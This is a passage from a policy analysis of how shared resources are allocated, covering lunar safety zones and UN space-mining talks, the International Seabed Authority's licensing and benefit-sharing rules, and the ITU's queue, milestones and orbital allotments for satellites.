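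There is a good physical reason to keep lunar landings away from existing equipment. The Moon has no air to slow flying dust, so a landing rocket throws grains a long way at high speed. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, a robotic probe that had been there for two and a half years. The astronauts brought pieces of the probe home, and engineers found that the landing had sandblasted it. In 2011 NASA recommended that new missions land at least two kilometres from the Apollo sites to protect them.

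The law of the sea already lets a state declare a zone of this kind around an oil platform in its offshore waters. Ships must stay out, but the zone is not regarded as annexing the water. UNCLOS normally caps these zones at 500 metres and forbids them where they would block essential shipping lanes, whereas the Accords let the state running the operation choose the size.

A zone with a radius of two kilometres covers more than twelve square kilometres, which would not hinder other countries on an open lunar plain. But the best-lit spots near the south pole are only a few hundred metres across, so one lander could put a whole site inside its zone. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described a cheap way to achieve the same result. A country could lay a simple solar radio telescope, little more than a long wire, along one of these well-lit ridges. Anyone who came close would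 ruin its measurements, so Article IX would support the country's objection to other visitors.

Whether a safety zone amounts to appropriation depends on how its operator treats others who want to enter. A zone that only requires visitors to give notice and coordinate takes nothing from them and does little more than implement Article IX. A zone is effectively occupation if its operator can indefinitely exclude others from a place that has no substitute. The Accords reduce this risk somewhat, because signatories also commit to free access to all areas of celestial bodies. However, the Accords set no maximum size for a zone, and a zone around a mine or base might last fifty years because it need not end until the operation does. No court or committee could rule on whether an operator's refusal to admit a visitor was reasonable.

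In 2019, a group of officials, lawyers and companies that had been meeting in The Hague had already proposed a tighter design. Their Building Blocks outlined an international framework for space mining, under which an operator would enter its project in an international registry and receive priority over a site, limited to a maximum area and period. Other states would recognise that priority. Priority would still go to whoever came first, but both that operator and the next would know when it ended. The Accords have no such registry and set no maximum area or period.

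### The UN working group in 2026

Since 2021 governments have been discussing space mining in a working group of COPUOS, which has more than a hundred members and decides by consensus, as CCAMLR does. The group has until 2027 to complete a set of recommended principles, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a web page of the UN space office, UNOOSA. The General Assembly might then adopt the principles in a non-binding resolution.

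Riordan and colleagues sorted the submissions that governments and observer organisations made in 2022 and 2023. Most non-Western countries wanted safeguards against first-come, first-served allocation. They argued that sites and deposits are limited and that a race for them would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Russia wanted resources to keep an international status even after extraction, and China wanted closer government supervision of private firms. Western governments mostly preferred to spread decisions among many actors, rely heavily on markets, and share benefits through a fund of voluntary contributions. Belgium was a partial exception, warning that rules made by single states or groups of states could deepen inequality. The study's evidence on non-Western countries is rather limited, since it comes mainly from Russia, Belarus and China.

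In April 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing states, raised a similar objection. It told the legal subcommittee that it was concerned about national laws allowing the exploitation of celestial bodies, and asked for rules that do not "leave behind or unfairly disadvantage" developing countries. The bloc is less united than its statement suggests. One member, the United Arab Emirates, has its own space-mining law, and India, whose diplomat read the statement, signed the Artemis Accords in 2023. The bloc's governments may object less to mining than to a race that most of them expect to lose. In the submissions from 2022 and 2023, no government asked for a mining freeze like the one the Antarctic parties had agreed to.

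The group's members remain far apart. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, written in July 2025 by the chair, Steven Freeland of Australia, and his deputy, Ayman Mahmoud Ahmed of Egypt, has one part on which members broadly shared an understanding and another on which they did not. The first part mostly repeats the Outer Space Treaty, with some additions. One is that states should give due regard to countries that cannot yet mine but may want to later, which is the closest that part comes to protecting latecomers.

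The second part contains nearly everything that would determine how resources are allocated. One provision would repeat the Accords' wording that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Another would allow temporary safety zones after notice to other states. A long list of topics for possible future work includes equitable benefit sharing, ownership rights, and an international mechanism to license mining and settle disputes. Space Renaissance International reported that a meeting in September 2025 had provisionally moved the language on extraction into the main text, and urged the full group to keep it there. The organization opposes the international licensing mechanism and considers national licensing sufficient.

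The draft's preamble describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space", in a line that is bracketed because members have not agreed on it. If ice is part of outer space, then Article II covers the ice in a crater as well as the crater itself, and ownership of the ice becomes much harder to argue for.

Freeland told the legal subcommittee in April 2026 that he and Ahmed would circulate a consolidated draft by early September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. The members agreed to hold up to six further meetings before the next annual session, aiming to reach consensus by 2027. The first took place on 24 September (Ünüvar 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*).

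The definition of space resources is also in dispute. The July 2025 draft covers extractable material, such as minerals, water and gases, and a bracketed phrase excludes satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. If members keep that phrase, the principles will not cover any of the three things that an AI satellite needs from space.

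## The deep seabed: licences from an international authority

The UN working group on space mining lists an international licensing body only as a topic for possible future work. The deep seabed has had such a body since 1994. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Kingston, Jamaica, has 169 member states plus the European Union. Under UNCLOS, nobody may explore or mine the international seabed (the Area) without a contract from the ISA. The ISA has granted exclusive rights to explore well over a million square kilometres, but no company has yet mined there commercially.

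### From Pardo's speech to Part XI

In 1965 John Mero published a book estimating how much copper, cobalt, nickel and manganese lay in nodules on the floor of the Pacific. That December, according to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), a committee reporting to a White House conference noted that a mining company would need exclusive rights to a large tract, which no government could grant outside its own jurisdiction. The freedom of the seas let a fishing crew keep its catch, but it gave a company that had spent years surveying a nodule field no right to stop rivals from dredging there. The committee proposed that a UN agency grant the exclusive rights.

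Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, took up the problem in a November 1967 speech that filled two meetings of a UN General Assembly committee. He feared that the technically advanced countries would put weapons on the seabed and take its minerals for themselves. A 1958 convention was also so loosely worded that coastal states might keep extending their continental shelves until they had divided the whole ocean floor. Pardo wanted a new agency to hold the seabed as a trustee for all countries and to control all activity there. He did not want the UN itself to run it because, he said, the countries able to mine would hardly accept a body where small states had "the same voting power as the United States or the Soviet Union". He was right about that, but he thought mining was much closer than it was, as Egede and Charles (2021) point out in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond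 National Jurisdiction*.

States negotiated for most of the next fifteen years, and the result was Part XI of UNCLOS, adopted in 1982. Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the ISA acts on mankind's behalf.

Part XI also settles who owns extracted material, a question that divides governments over lunar ice. It calls deposits still in the ground "resources", which nobody can sell, and calls them "minerals" once a miner has recovered them. A miner who follows the rules owns the minerals on recovery, and the parties to UNCLOS may not recognise title to minerals recovered in any other way.

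### An application, in square kilometres

A company that wants to explore for nodules first needs a sponsoring state, normally the country of its nationality. If another country or its nationals control the company, both countries must sponsor it. The sponsor signs a certificate accepting responsibility for making the company follow the rules. But a sponsor that has passed and enforced reasonable laws is not liable for damage the company causes, so if the company cannot pay, no state has to cover the shortfall.

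The rest of the procedure comes from the nodule regulations of the International Seabed Authority (2013). The company pays a $500,000 fee, shows that it has the money and technical skill, and submits a map of an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. It also submits its survey data for both parts. An expert panel, the Legal and Technical Commission, checks the data and advises the ISA's 36-member Council, which decides which part the company gets. The ISA keeps the other part as a reserved area for its own planned mining body or for developing states.

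Parents use the same method when they let one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. The company doesn't know which part it will get, so it has good reason to divide the site fairly. But the method works best when both sides can judge what each part is worth. The ISA relies largely on the applicant's own samples, which were 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some reserved areas and up to 100 in others (International Seabed Authority, 2024). An applicant must submit the data it has on both parts, but even an honest division can be a poor one when the samples are 100 kilometres apart.

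The regulations let a contractor begin with up to 150,000 square kilometres. It must give up 20 per cent of the original area within three years, another 10 per cent within five and a further 20 per cent after eight, which leaves 75,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Panama. Because half of the area applied for goes to the reserve, a company that wants the maximum must apply for about 300,000 square kilometres. It would eventually keep a quarter of that, and another quarter would return to the open seabed. Japan's contractor, one of the pioneer investors that staked sites before UNCLOS came into force, followed this pattern, contributing a reserved area of 150,000 square kilometres and keeping 75,000.

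Later applicants have asked for less. The ISA's policy brief treats 150,000 square kilometres as the maximum for the whole application, including the reserved part. A British company's second site, from 2016, covers 74,919 square kilometres, with another 74,904 in the reserve. A contractor with no more than 75,000 square kilometres need not surrender any, so the surrender rule no longer affects a typical newcomer. The rule was the closest thing in the regulations to a milestone, although it depended on elapsed time and not on whether the contractor had done anything with the area.

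The ISA considers applications in the order they arrive. It holds no auction and does not compare rival plans for the same ground, so the first qualified applicant gets the site, though it must give up half of the area it surveyed. The Antarctic minerals convention of 1988 would have given the earliest applicant no such advantage. For the seabed, the main check on a land rush is a limit on each sponsoring state. Including the new site, the areas a state sponsors outside the reserved areas may not exceed 30 per cent of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around that site, or 120,000 square kilometres. A state that already sponsors a 75,000-square-kilometre site within the circle therefore cannot add another of the same size.

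Once the Commission recommends an application, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council takes no decision, the application normally counts as approved after sixty days.

The contract gives the company the exclusive right to explore for fifteen years and priority if it later applies to mine the same area. In return, the company must train people from developing countries and review its progress with the ISA every five years. It can ask for extensions of up to five years each. The ISA must grant one if the company has tried in good faith to fulfil the contract and either has been delayed by something beyond its control or economic conditions don't justify mining.

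### Who has taken the reserved half

By 2024, applicants had contributed 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule-bearing seabed to the reserve. Contractors sponsored by seven developing states (Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, Jamaica and China) had taken up 502,411 square kilometres of it, a little over a third.

This is a better record than the rest of the regime has, but foreign mining companies back several of the seven contractors. China's seabed research agency contributed 150,000 square kilometres to the reserve, and in 2017 a Chinese state company, China Minmetals, took 72,745 square kilometres out of it, including some that the agency had contributed. UNCLOS doesn't define "developing state", so China and Singapore qualify on the same terms as Kiribati.

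The ISA relaxed the system for two other kinds of ore, the metal sulphides around hot springs and the cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains. Applicants had trouble finding two sites of equal value, so the Council let them offer a stake in a future joint venture instead of a reserved area. Every sulphide applicant chose the joint venture, as did three of the four crust applicants. The fourth, Russia's natural resources ministry, offered a reserved area. A stake in a working mine might be worth more to humanity than an unmined stretch of seabed, but the ISA's own mining body is meant to hold that stake, and it does not yet operate.

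### The Enterprise and what the 1994 Agreement removed

Part XI's drafters wanted humanity to mine the seabed as well as license others to mine it. They created the Enterprise, an arm of the ISA that would mine, transport, process and sell the metals. A new company with no money, equipment or customers would have had little chance against established firms, so the 1982 text gave it help with all three.

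Member states had to fund the Enterprise's first mine. If the Enterprise could not buy equivalent mining technology on the open market, contractors had to license theirs to it on fair commercial terms. A contractor could use someone else's technology only if the owner promised in writing to license it to the Enterprise on the same terms. The contractors' duties were to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

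The 1982 text also limited how much nickel the seabed could supply, mainly to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land. Seabed mines could supply as much as world demand had grown in the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 per cent of any growth after that. If the world had used a million tonnes of nickel in the year before those five years, and demand had grown by 3 per cent a year, the limit would have been about 180,000 tonnes in the first year of mining, of which about 159,000 came from the first five years' growth. It would have reached almost 400,000 tonnes by the tenth year. The text reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and capped any single mine at 46,500, which would have left room for three other mines of the largest size in the first year.

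If companies had applied to produce more than the limit allowed, the Council would have chosen among them, favouring those most likely to deliver, those offering the ISA earlier revenue, and those that had already invested the most. Applicants it turned away would have had priority in the next round.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany refused to join UNCLOS, and Nandan and colleagues name Part XI as the main reason. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990 to find a compromise. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement revising Part XI, citing "a growing reliance on market principles". UNCLOS came into force four months later.

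The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) shows how much the 1994 Agreement changed. The Agreement replaced the nickel limit with ordinary trade rules, including a ban on most subsidies. Developing countries whose mines suffer from seabed competition can instead receive help from a fund, which the ISA finances with the money left after its running costs. Contractors no longer have to license their technology, though the ISA may ask them to help the Enterprise or a developing state obtain it on commercial terms.

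The 1994 Agreement kept the Enterprise but removed the support meant to make it viable. No state has to finance it, and its first mines must be joint ventures. Until it operates independently, the ISA's secretariat performs its functions, mostly monitoring metal markets and assessing data. The Council has to consider making the Enterprise independent only once it has licensed another operator's mine or received an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. Egede and Charles found that the Enterprise had yet to begin work in 2021.

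A contractor can apply to explore the reserved area it contributed if neither the Enterprise nor a developing state takes it up within fifteen years. That period starts when the area is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. Because the Enterprise has never become independent, the period hasn't started, even for sites reserved in the 1980s.

Nandan and colleagues credit the 1994 Agreement with making wide membership possible and giving investors stability. They are hardly neutral, since Nandan chaired the group that negotiated it and later became the ISA's first secretary-general. Egede and Charles conclude that it weakened the common-heritage principle. Both assessments are sound. The United Kingdom and Germany joined, and the ISA could not have claimed to govern the seabed for humanity if most industrial countries had stayed out. The United States, whose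 objections the Agreement was largely meant to meet, still has not ratified UNCLOS.

### What a member state would receive

The Agreement left benefit sharing in place. Article 140 requires the ISA to share the financial benefits of mining equitably, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The ISA first pays its running costs from its income. It may then share the remainder among states, fund the Enterprise, or compensate countries whose land-based mining has suffered.

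Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's Greenpeace-commissioned study, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, estimates the payments if six mines open by the early 2030s. It uses a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the ISA and a sharing formula from a 2025 report to the ISA's finance committee. The figures are yearly and in 2018 dollars. The last row is a separate calculation that divides the total royalties implied by the study equally among the ISA's 169 member states.

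| Recipient | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African state | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |
| Equal share for each of 169 states | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |

The average African state would receive 0.49 per cent of all royalties, which implies total royalties of about $700 million a year in the best period, or roughly nine cents for each person alive. The average Pacific island state would receive less in a year than the ISA charges to process one exploration application.

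Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet contrast these payments with the contractors' share, which is 98 per cent of revenue at first and about 94 per cent later, or $12.1 billion a year. This comparison makes the arrangement look more lopsided than it is, because the $12.1 billion has to pay for the ships, machinery, processing plants and crews. They acknowledge this and say that public information is not enough to estimate the profit reliably. Their main point, which does not depend on the comparison, is that even a perfectly fair formula from the finance committee would divide only a small sum, and the ISA plans no guaranteed minimum payment. The scenario assumes only six mines, though, so a much larger industry would pay more.

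States might not receive cash. In July 2025 the ISA's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, asked the secretariat to develop a Common Heritage Fund as one possible way to distribute the money. Cooper, in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the ISA, proposes distributing most of the fund through national envelopes. Each envelope would set the maximum a country could receive, and its government would have to submit a suitable project to draw on it. The size of the envelope would be based on dividing the country's share of world population by its income per person and taking the square root of the result, with an adjustment for vulnerability. Under that formula, a country with four times the population of another, and the same income per person, gets twice as much. So does a country with a quarter of the income per person of another of the same size. Small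 countries would still get little in absolute terms, even if they are poor. Other grants would go to research and training centres.

A few hundred thousand dollars makes no difference to a national budget, but the pooled money could pay for a research programme, and the ISA could check how recipients spent it. However, Gu (2026) argues in *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* that a fund controlled by the ISA would leave less money for the states and peoples that the drafters of UNCLOS meant to help by redistributing wealth.

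UNCLOS also has a less familiar duty to share the value of resources a state already controls. A coastal state can have rights over its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, which shrinks the Area. In exchange for these rights, states accepted Article 82, which requires a coastal state to pay part of the value of any oil or minerals it extracts there, for the ISA to pass on to other member states. The rate starts at 1 per cent in the sixth year of production and rises to 7 per cent from the twelfth. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral do not have to pay. This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to an international levy on a national resource.

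### Contracts without mines

By 2021 the ISA had awarded 31 exploration contracts to 22 contractors. It has never issued a contract for commercial mining. The first seven contractors, the pioneer investors, signed in 2001 and 2002, and the ISA expected them to move on to mining after fifteen years. Instead, according to Brekke's *ISA Draft Regulations for Exploitation* (2018), all seven received five-year extensions. In practice they could not apply for a mining licence, because the ISA had not written the rules for one. According to Gu, it began that work in 2014.

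The ISA needs those rules, and rules on sharing the proceeds, before mining can begin. The Council must adopt both by consensus, so states that want to mine worry that opponents will prolong the negotiations. The 1994 Agreement addresses this with the two-year rule. If a state tells the ISA that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council must finish the rules within two years. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application on the basis of UNCLOS and any draft rules it has provisionally adopted.

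Nauru, a Pacific island state with about twelve thousand people, used the two-year rule in June 2021. It sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, a Canadian mining company's subsidiary, which had held 74,830 square kilometres of reserved ground since 2011. The two years ran out in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished.

Governments disagreed about what should happen next. The Agreement says the Council "shall" approve, which supports Nauru's side. The deadline would also have no effect if the Council could refuse every application for lack of rules. The other side relies on the word "consider", which would be pointless if the Council had no choice, and on the ISA's separate duty to protect the marine environment. It is hard to see how the Council could judge whether a mine protects the environment without standards. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet report that the Council and a majority of states have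 taken the second view, though they call the legal position highly contested. No court has had to decide the question, because the ISA has approved no mine under the rule. In 2025 the Canadian parent company turned to the United States for a licence instead.

The two-year rule was meant to reverse the usual effect of delay in a body that works by consensus, so that miners would benefit if members failed to agree. Fishing fleets gained from such a failure in the Southern Ocean, where the zone rule for krill lapsed when members could not agree. But a treaty deadline is useful only if members are willing to apply it. The majority has so far refused to read the seabed rule as its drafters intended, so delay has kept the nodules on the seabed.

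The Council met in Kingston from 13 to 24 July 2026. It delayed the mining rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

### Design or economics?

For most of the ISA's history, economics explains the lack of mines better than the regime's design does. The best evidence comes from four groups of companies that received exploration licences from the US government in 1984, outside the treaty system. They owed nothing to the Enterprise and faced no nickel limit, but none of them opened a mine either. The reserved nodule areas lie under more than four kilometres of water, and mines on land could supply the same metals for less. The original Part XI also did not deter everyone. The pioneer investors explored their sites when the burdensome 1982 text was the only version available,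 although most of them had government backing and did not need an early profit.

Economics explains the lack of mining much less well after 2021. At least one company wanted to start, and the ISA had spent seven years on the rules without finishing them. The delay comes partly from the consensus requirement and partly from the growing number of governments that now favour a pause or a moratorium on environmental grounds. Those governments do not see the lack of mines as a failure of the regime. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet also recommend a moratorium, partly because the sharing scheme offers developing states so little in return for the damage.

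The ISA has distributed sites reasonably well. Russia, China, Japan, France and the United Kingdom have accepted its decisions about who explores where, and no two contractors hold the same nodule ground. But exploration rights are easy to grant while nobody is making money from them, and the ISA has not had to collect a royalty or close a profitable mine.

Nobody knows whether the Enterprise would have mined competently or whether the nickel formula would have protected producers on land, because states withdrew the Enterprise's support and abolished the formula before either could operate. The industrial countries insisted on these changes in 1994, when no company was mining and the first payments were probably decades away.

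## Radio spectrum and orbits: queues, reserved shares and auctions

Nobody yet profits from mining the seabed that the International Seabed Authority allocates, but phone companies and satellite operators already earn enormous sums from radio frequencies. The rules for sharing spectrum have therefore had to work while companies were making money from it. A state that wants frequencies for satellites joins a queue at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU also reserves a position in geostationary orbit, with some frequencies, for every member country. Many governments auction licences for spectrum use within their borders.

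### A resource that nobody can use up

Spectrum is rivalrous: if two transmitters in the same area use the same frequency at the same time, a receiver may pick up a useless mixture of both signals. But the frequency is as good as before as soon as one of them switches off, whereas krill take time to breed and seabed nodules take millions of years to grow.

A limit on total use, like the krill catch limit, would therefore be pointless for spectrum, because nobody needs to save any for later. Hoarding spectrum also does more harm than hoarding seabed nodules, because nodules that a company leaves unmined for ten years are still there, while the phone calls that an unused frequency could have carried are lost.

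Users can share spectrum if they are separated by frequency, place, time or direction. Direction matters most in the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day and stays over the same spot, so a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. The orbit has plenty of physical room, but a dish can't easily separate two satellites that use the same frequencies from nearly the same direction. With the usual gap of two degrees, the orbit has 180 positions, about 1,500 kilometres apart. Operators once needed gaps of more than three degrees, which left fewer than 120. Satellites that use different frequencies or serve different continents can sit closer together, so 180 is only a rough limit for any one band.

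Satellites in low orbit cross the sky in minutes. Two low-orbit constellations using the same frequencies interfere whenever a satellite from each lines up with the same ground station. This happens more often as the constellations grow.

### How the queue works

A company can't file with the ITU itself, so a government has to file for it. The filing describes the system's frequencies, orbits and number of satellites. For most commercial systems, the date the ITU receives the detailed version, called a coordination request, sets the system's place in the queue.

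The government must then coordinate with the states ahead of it whose systems its own might disturb. For geostationary satellites, the usual test is whether the new system would raise the noise in the other system's receivers by more than 6 per cent. Engineers from the two sides adjust power levels and beam shapes until both sides can accept the result. The ITU does not choose between them. If the talks fail, the later system can usually still operate, but it has to stop any harmful interference it causes to the earlier one.

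The operator must bring the system into use within seven years of the filing. The ITU then records the frequencies in its Master International Frequency Register, and other states have to respect them. Registration protects the satellites from interference but not from collisions.

A state does not own its orbital position, because the Outer Space Treaty's rule of non-appropriation covers orbits. But Galeriu (2018), in *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space*, points out that no rule makes a state give the position back when its satellite wears out, typically after about fifteen years. The state can launch a replacement and keep the position, much like a rent-free lease with no end date.

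States mostly respect the register although the ITU cannot impose sanctions. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) emphasise mutual vulnerability in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, a study of what settlers could learn from the ITU and the postal union. An operator that ignores its neighbours' signals can expect interference with its own.

### Tonga's orbital slots

Until 1999, filing with the ITU was free, and a state did not have to show that it had a satellite or the money to buy one. Some states filed for systems that nobody had a real plan to build, which the industry calls paper satellites. The best-known case is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people.

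The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then dominated international satellite links. According to van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, Nilson had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming orbital positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. He began lobbying the king of Tonga in 1987. On 23 March 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen positions, almost 9 per cent of the world's total. Tongasat, a company in which the king's daughter was the largest shareholder, planned to lease them for about $2 million a year each.

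Intelsat accused Tongasat of financial speculation, and Colombia complained that Tonga was in effect laying claim to the orbit. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six orbital positions and give up the other ten. It soon added three more, and its nine positions made it the sixth-largest claimant in the world.

Satellites then moved into some of the positions Tonga had held only on paper. In August 1993 a Russian satellite moved to Tonga's position at 134° East, was renamed Tonga Star 1, and began commercial service the following month. About a decade later Tongasat bought an ageing American satellite and moved it to 70° East. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted the suspicion that this satellite was only a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the position away.

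Tonga was speculating, as its critics claimed. But American-owned satellites occupied almost half of the geostationary positions at the time, and the United States had got those positions from the same queue by arriving earlier. Tongasat's customers also paid considerably less than the established operators charged. The venture is harder to defend on the basis of its benefits to Tonga, because Van Fossen found that it enriched members of the ruling elite and did little for the country's development.

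The ITU introduced filing fees in 1999, but they only recover its costs. By 2017 they ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros, which is trivial compared with the price of a satellite. In 2009 the ITU asked its members to remove unused entries from its register. Governments and the ITU removed 145 satellite networks from the register, 45 per cent of those the ITU had investigated.

The ITU found it hard to check whether a satellite existed because it was reluctant to contradict a government. Iran declared that it was using a position at 26° East for a satellite called Zohreh-2. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which rules on such cases, had reason to think that other satellites had been passing through the position to make it look occupied. France, next in the queue, argued that Iran had lost its claim. The board left Iran's entry in place and told the countries concerned, including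 Saudi Arabia, to coordinate, which took another two years.

### Filings for hundreds of thousands of satellites

Low-orbit constellations have greatly increased the number of satellites that states file for. Falle, Wright, Boley and Byers reported in *Science* in 2023 that states had filed for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. In October 2023 SpaceX filed for 29,988 through Tonga, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*. The network's name, ESIAFI II, recalls ESIAFI-1, the old satellite that Tongasat had moved to 70° East.

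In late December 2025 China filed for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the applicant was a research institute registered in Hebei Province that same month. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, a column in the trade publication PolicyTracker, added that the institute had no website, although its members included universities and established companies. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, compared this larger total with the 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites then in orbit.

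Chinese news outlets replied that the filings were lawful and not a final deployment plan, according to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*. They have a point, because a state can shrink a filing and keep its place in the queue, but adding satellites generally means a new place at the back. A careful applicant therefore asks for the most it could ever want. The FCC, the American regulator, approved a million data-centre satellites for SpaceX in November 2026, so China's numbers are not the largest.

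Over-filing puts much less burden on the applicant than on those who apply later. A newcomer on the same frequencies has to coordinate with a constellation that may never exist, and it can't design around that constellation because nobody knows how many satellites it will end up with. Electricity grids now have a similar problem with speculative requests to connect data centres.

### The 2019 milestones, worked for 1,000 satellites

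One satellite in one orbital plane is enough to bring a constellation into use, so before 2019 a state could secure frequencies for thousands of satellites by launching one. The ITU's conference in Sharm El-Sheikh changed this with Resolution 35, which sets deployment deadlines. ITU (2019) presented the deadlines as a way to regulate large constellations. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022), an ITU presentation, describes them as a balance between preventing the warehousing of spectrum and letting operators build at a practical pace.

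The first satellite must still be in use within seven years. The operator then has two more years to deploy 10 per cent of the constellation, five to deploy half, and seven to deploy all of it. An operator that misses a milestone keeps its place in the queue but loses part of its allocation. If it misses the 10 per cent milestone, its constellation can be no larger than ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit. The limit falls to twice that number at the 50 per cent milestone, and to the number in orbit at the last one.

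Suppose a state files for 1,000 satellites and its operator runs late throughout.

| Years after filing | Satellites due | Satellites in orbit | Largest constellation still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| 12 | 300 (half of 600) | 200 | 400 |
| 14 | 400 | 350 | 350 |

The operator ends with exactly what it built. It would have kept all 1,000 if it had deployed 100, 500 and 1,000 on time.

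An operator that files for 1,000 satellites with no intention of building them can keep its full claim until year nine by launching a single satellite in year seven. The limit then falls to ten satellites, to two in year twelve, and to one in year fourteen. For CTC-1, whose coordination request dates from December 2025, one satellite by the end of 2032 would hold the claim to all 96,714 until the end of 2034. To keep the full claim beyond 2034, China would need 9,672 satellites in orbit by then, at least five times its present fleet.

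The milestones, as the ITU adopted them, also apply only to specified bands between 10.7 and 51.4 gigahertz. The W-band frequencies in SpaceX's Tongan filing are higher than that, so one satellite would have been enough to secure all 29,988.

Whether milestones work depends on how strictly regulators apply them, and the best test so far comes from Liechtenstein, which holds two filings that together cover 576 satellites. A German company, Rivada, was to build the network. In 2023 the ITU excused it from the 10 per cent milestone after reviewing its funding and contracts. Liechtenstein withdrew the licences in 2024 after a dispute over a performance bond, a deposit the company would lose if it failed to deliver, and replaced Rivada with the British company Open Cosmos. The Liechtenstein Office for Communications' *Decision on the provisional allocation of frequencies* (2026) made the new operators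 responsible for reaching the 50 per cent milestone at their own expense.

That meant 144 satellites by 10 June 2026 and another 144 by 18 September. Open Cosmos launched two prototypes in January, then asked for more time because India had grounded the rocket it planned to use, according to SpaceNews' *Open Cosmos seeks deadline extension for broadband constellation* (2026). In July the board withheld the extension and asked what the company had done to develop the project, according to de Selding's *ITU board wants more details before accepting deadline extension for Open Cosmos*. At about the same time, it refused Australia more time for the Optus 11 satellite on the ground that buying an untested design was a known risk, which de Selding (2026) saw as a harder line. But at its next meeting, in late October, the board extended Open Cosmos's deadline and cut the constellation by half (de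 Selding, 2026).

A cut of half is generous, because the formula would have left room for only four satellites if the two prototypes were all that was in orbit at the deadlines. The board let the project continue, which seems fair to a company whose rocket failed, but anyone behind Liechtenstein in the queue must now wait longer.

National regulators also set their own milestones and sometimes waive them. The FCC required Amazon to launch half of its 3,232 broadband satellites by 30 July 2026. In June, when the company was clearly going to miss the date, the FCC waived the requirement, according to Ars Technica's *FCC lifts looming deadline for Amazon Leo satellite broadband constellation* (2026). It is much harder for a regulator to take spectrum from a company that has already spent billions than from one that has built nothing.

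### The Bogotá Declaration and the reserved share

Long before Tonga exploited the queue, developing countries saw that the best positions might be gone by the time they could afford a satellite. In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries on the equator met in Bogotá and claimed sovereignty over the segments of the geostationary orbit above their territory.

The declaring states argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it, not part of outer space. The Outer Space Treaty does not define where space begins, which left some room for the claim. They wanted other states to ask permission before putting a satellite in the segments above their territory, and they regarded the segments above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind.

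Physics does not support the claim to sovereignty over the orbit. A satellite stays over Ecuador because of the mass of the whole planet and the satellite's own height and speed, and Ecuador contributes no more to this than Norway does. Other governments overwhelmingly rejected the claim, and operators went on placing satellites there without asking permission. In 2000 the UN's space committee endorsed a paper that treated the orbit as part of outer space, where sovereignty claims are banned. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country, with the qualification "in accordance with international law".

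Galeriu reports that some scholars doubt the equatorial states ever wanted to own the orbit and think they were putting political pressure on the countries filling it. If so, they had some success. The ITU's constitution now calls frequencies and orbits limited natural resources and requires states to share them equitably, with attention to the needs of developing countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries."

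The more practical result was the allotment plan, which ITU conferences drew up in 1985 and 1988. The plan gives every member state at least one geostationary position, with a beam that covers its territory and 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction. The frequencies are separate from those that commercial operators use most. A state does not have to queue for its allotment, which does not lapse after seven years. Similar plans for satellite television date from 1977 and 1983.

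An allotment is a right, but few poor countries can do much with it. A satellite might cost more than $100 million, and one that serves a single small country will rarely attract enough customers to pay for itself. An operator that also wants to cover neighbouring countries needs a further filing, and such filings have filled the reserved bands with other systems. Over the years, their signals have degraded some unused allotments.

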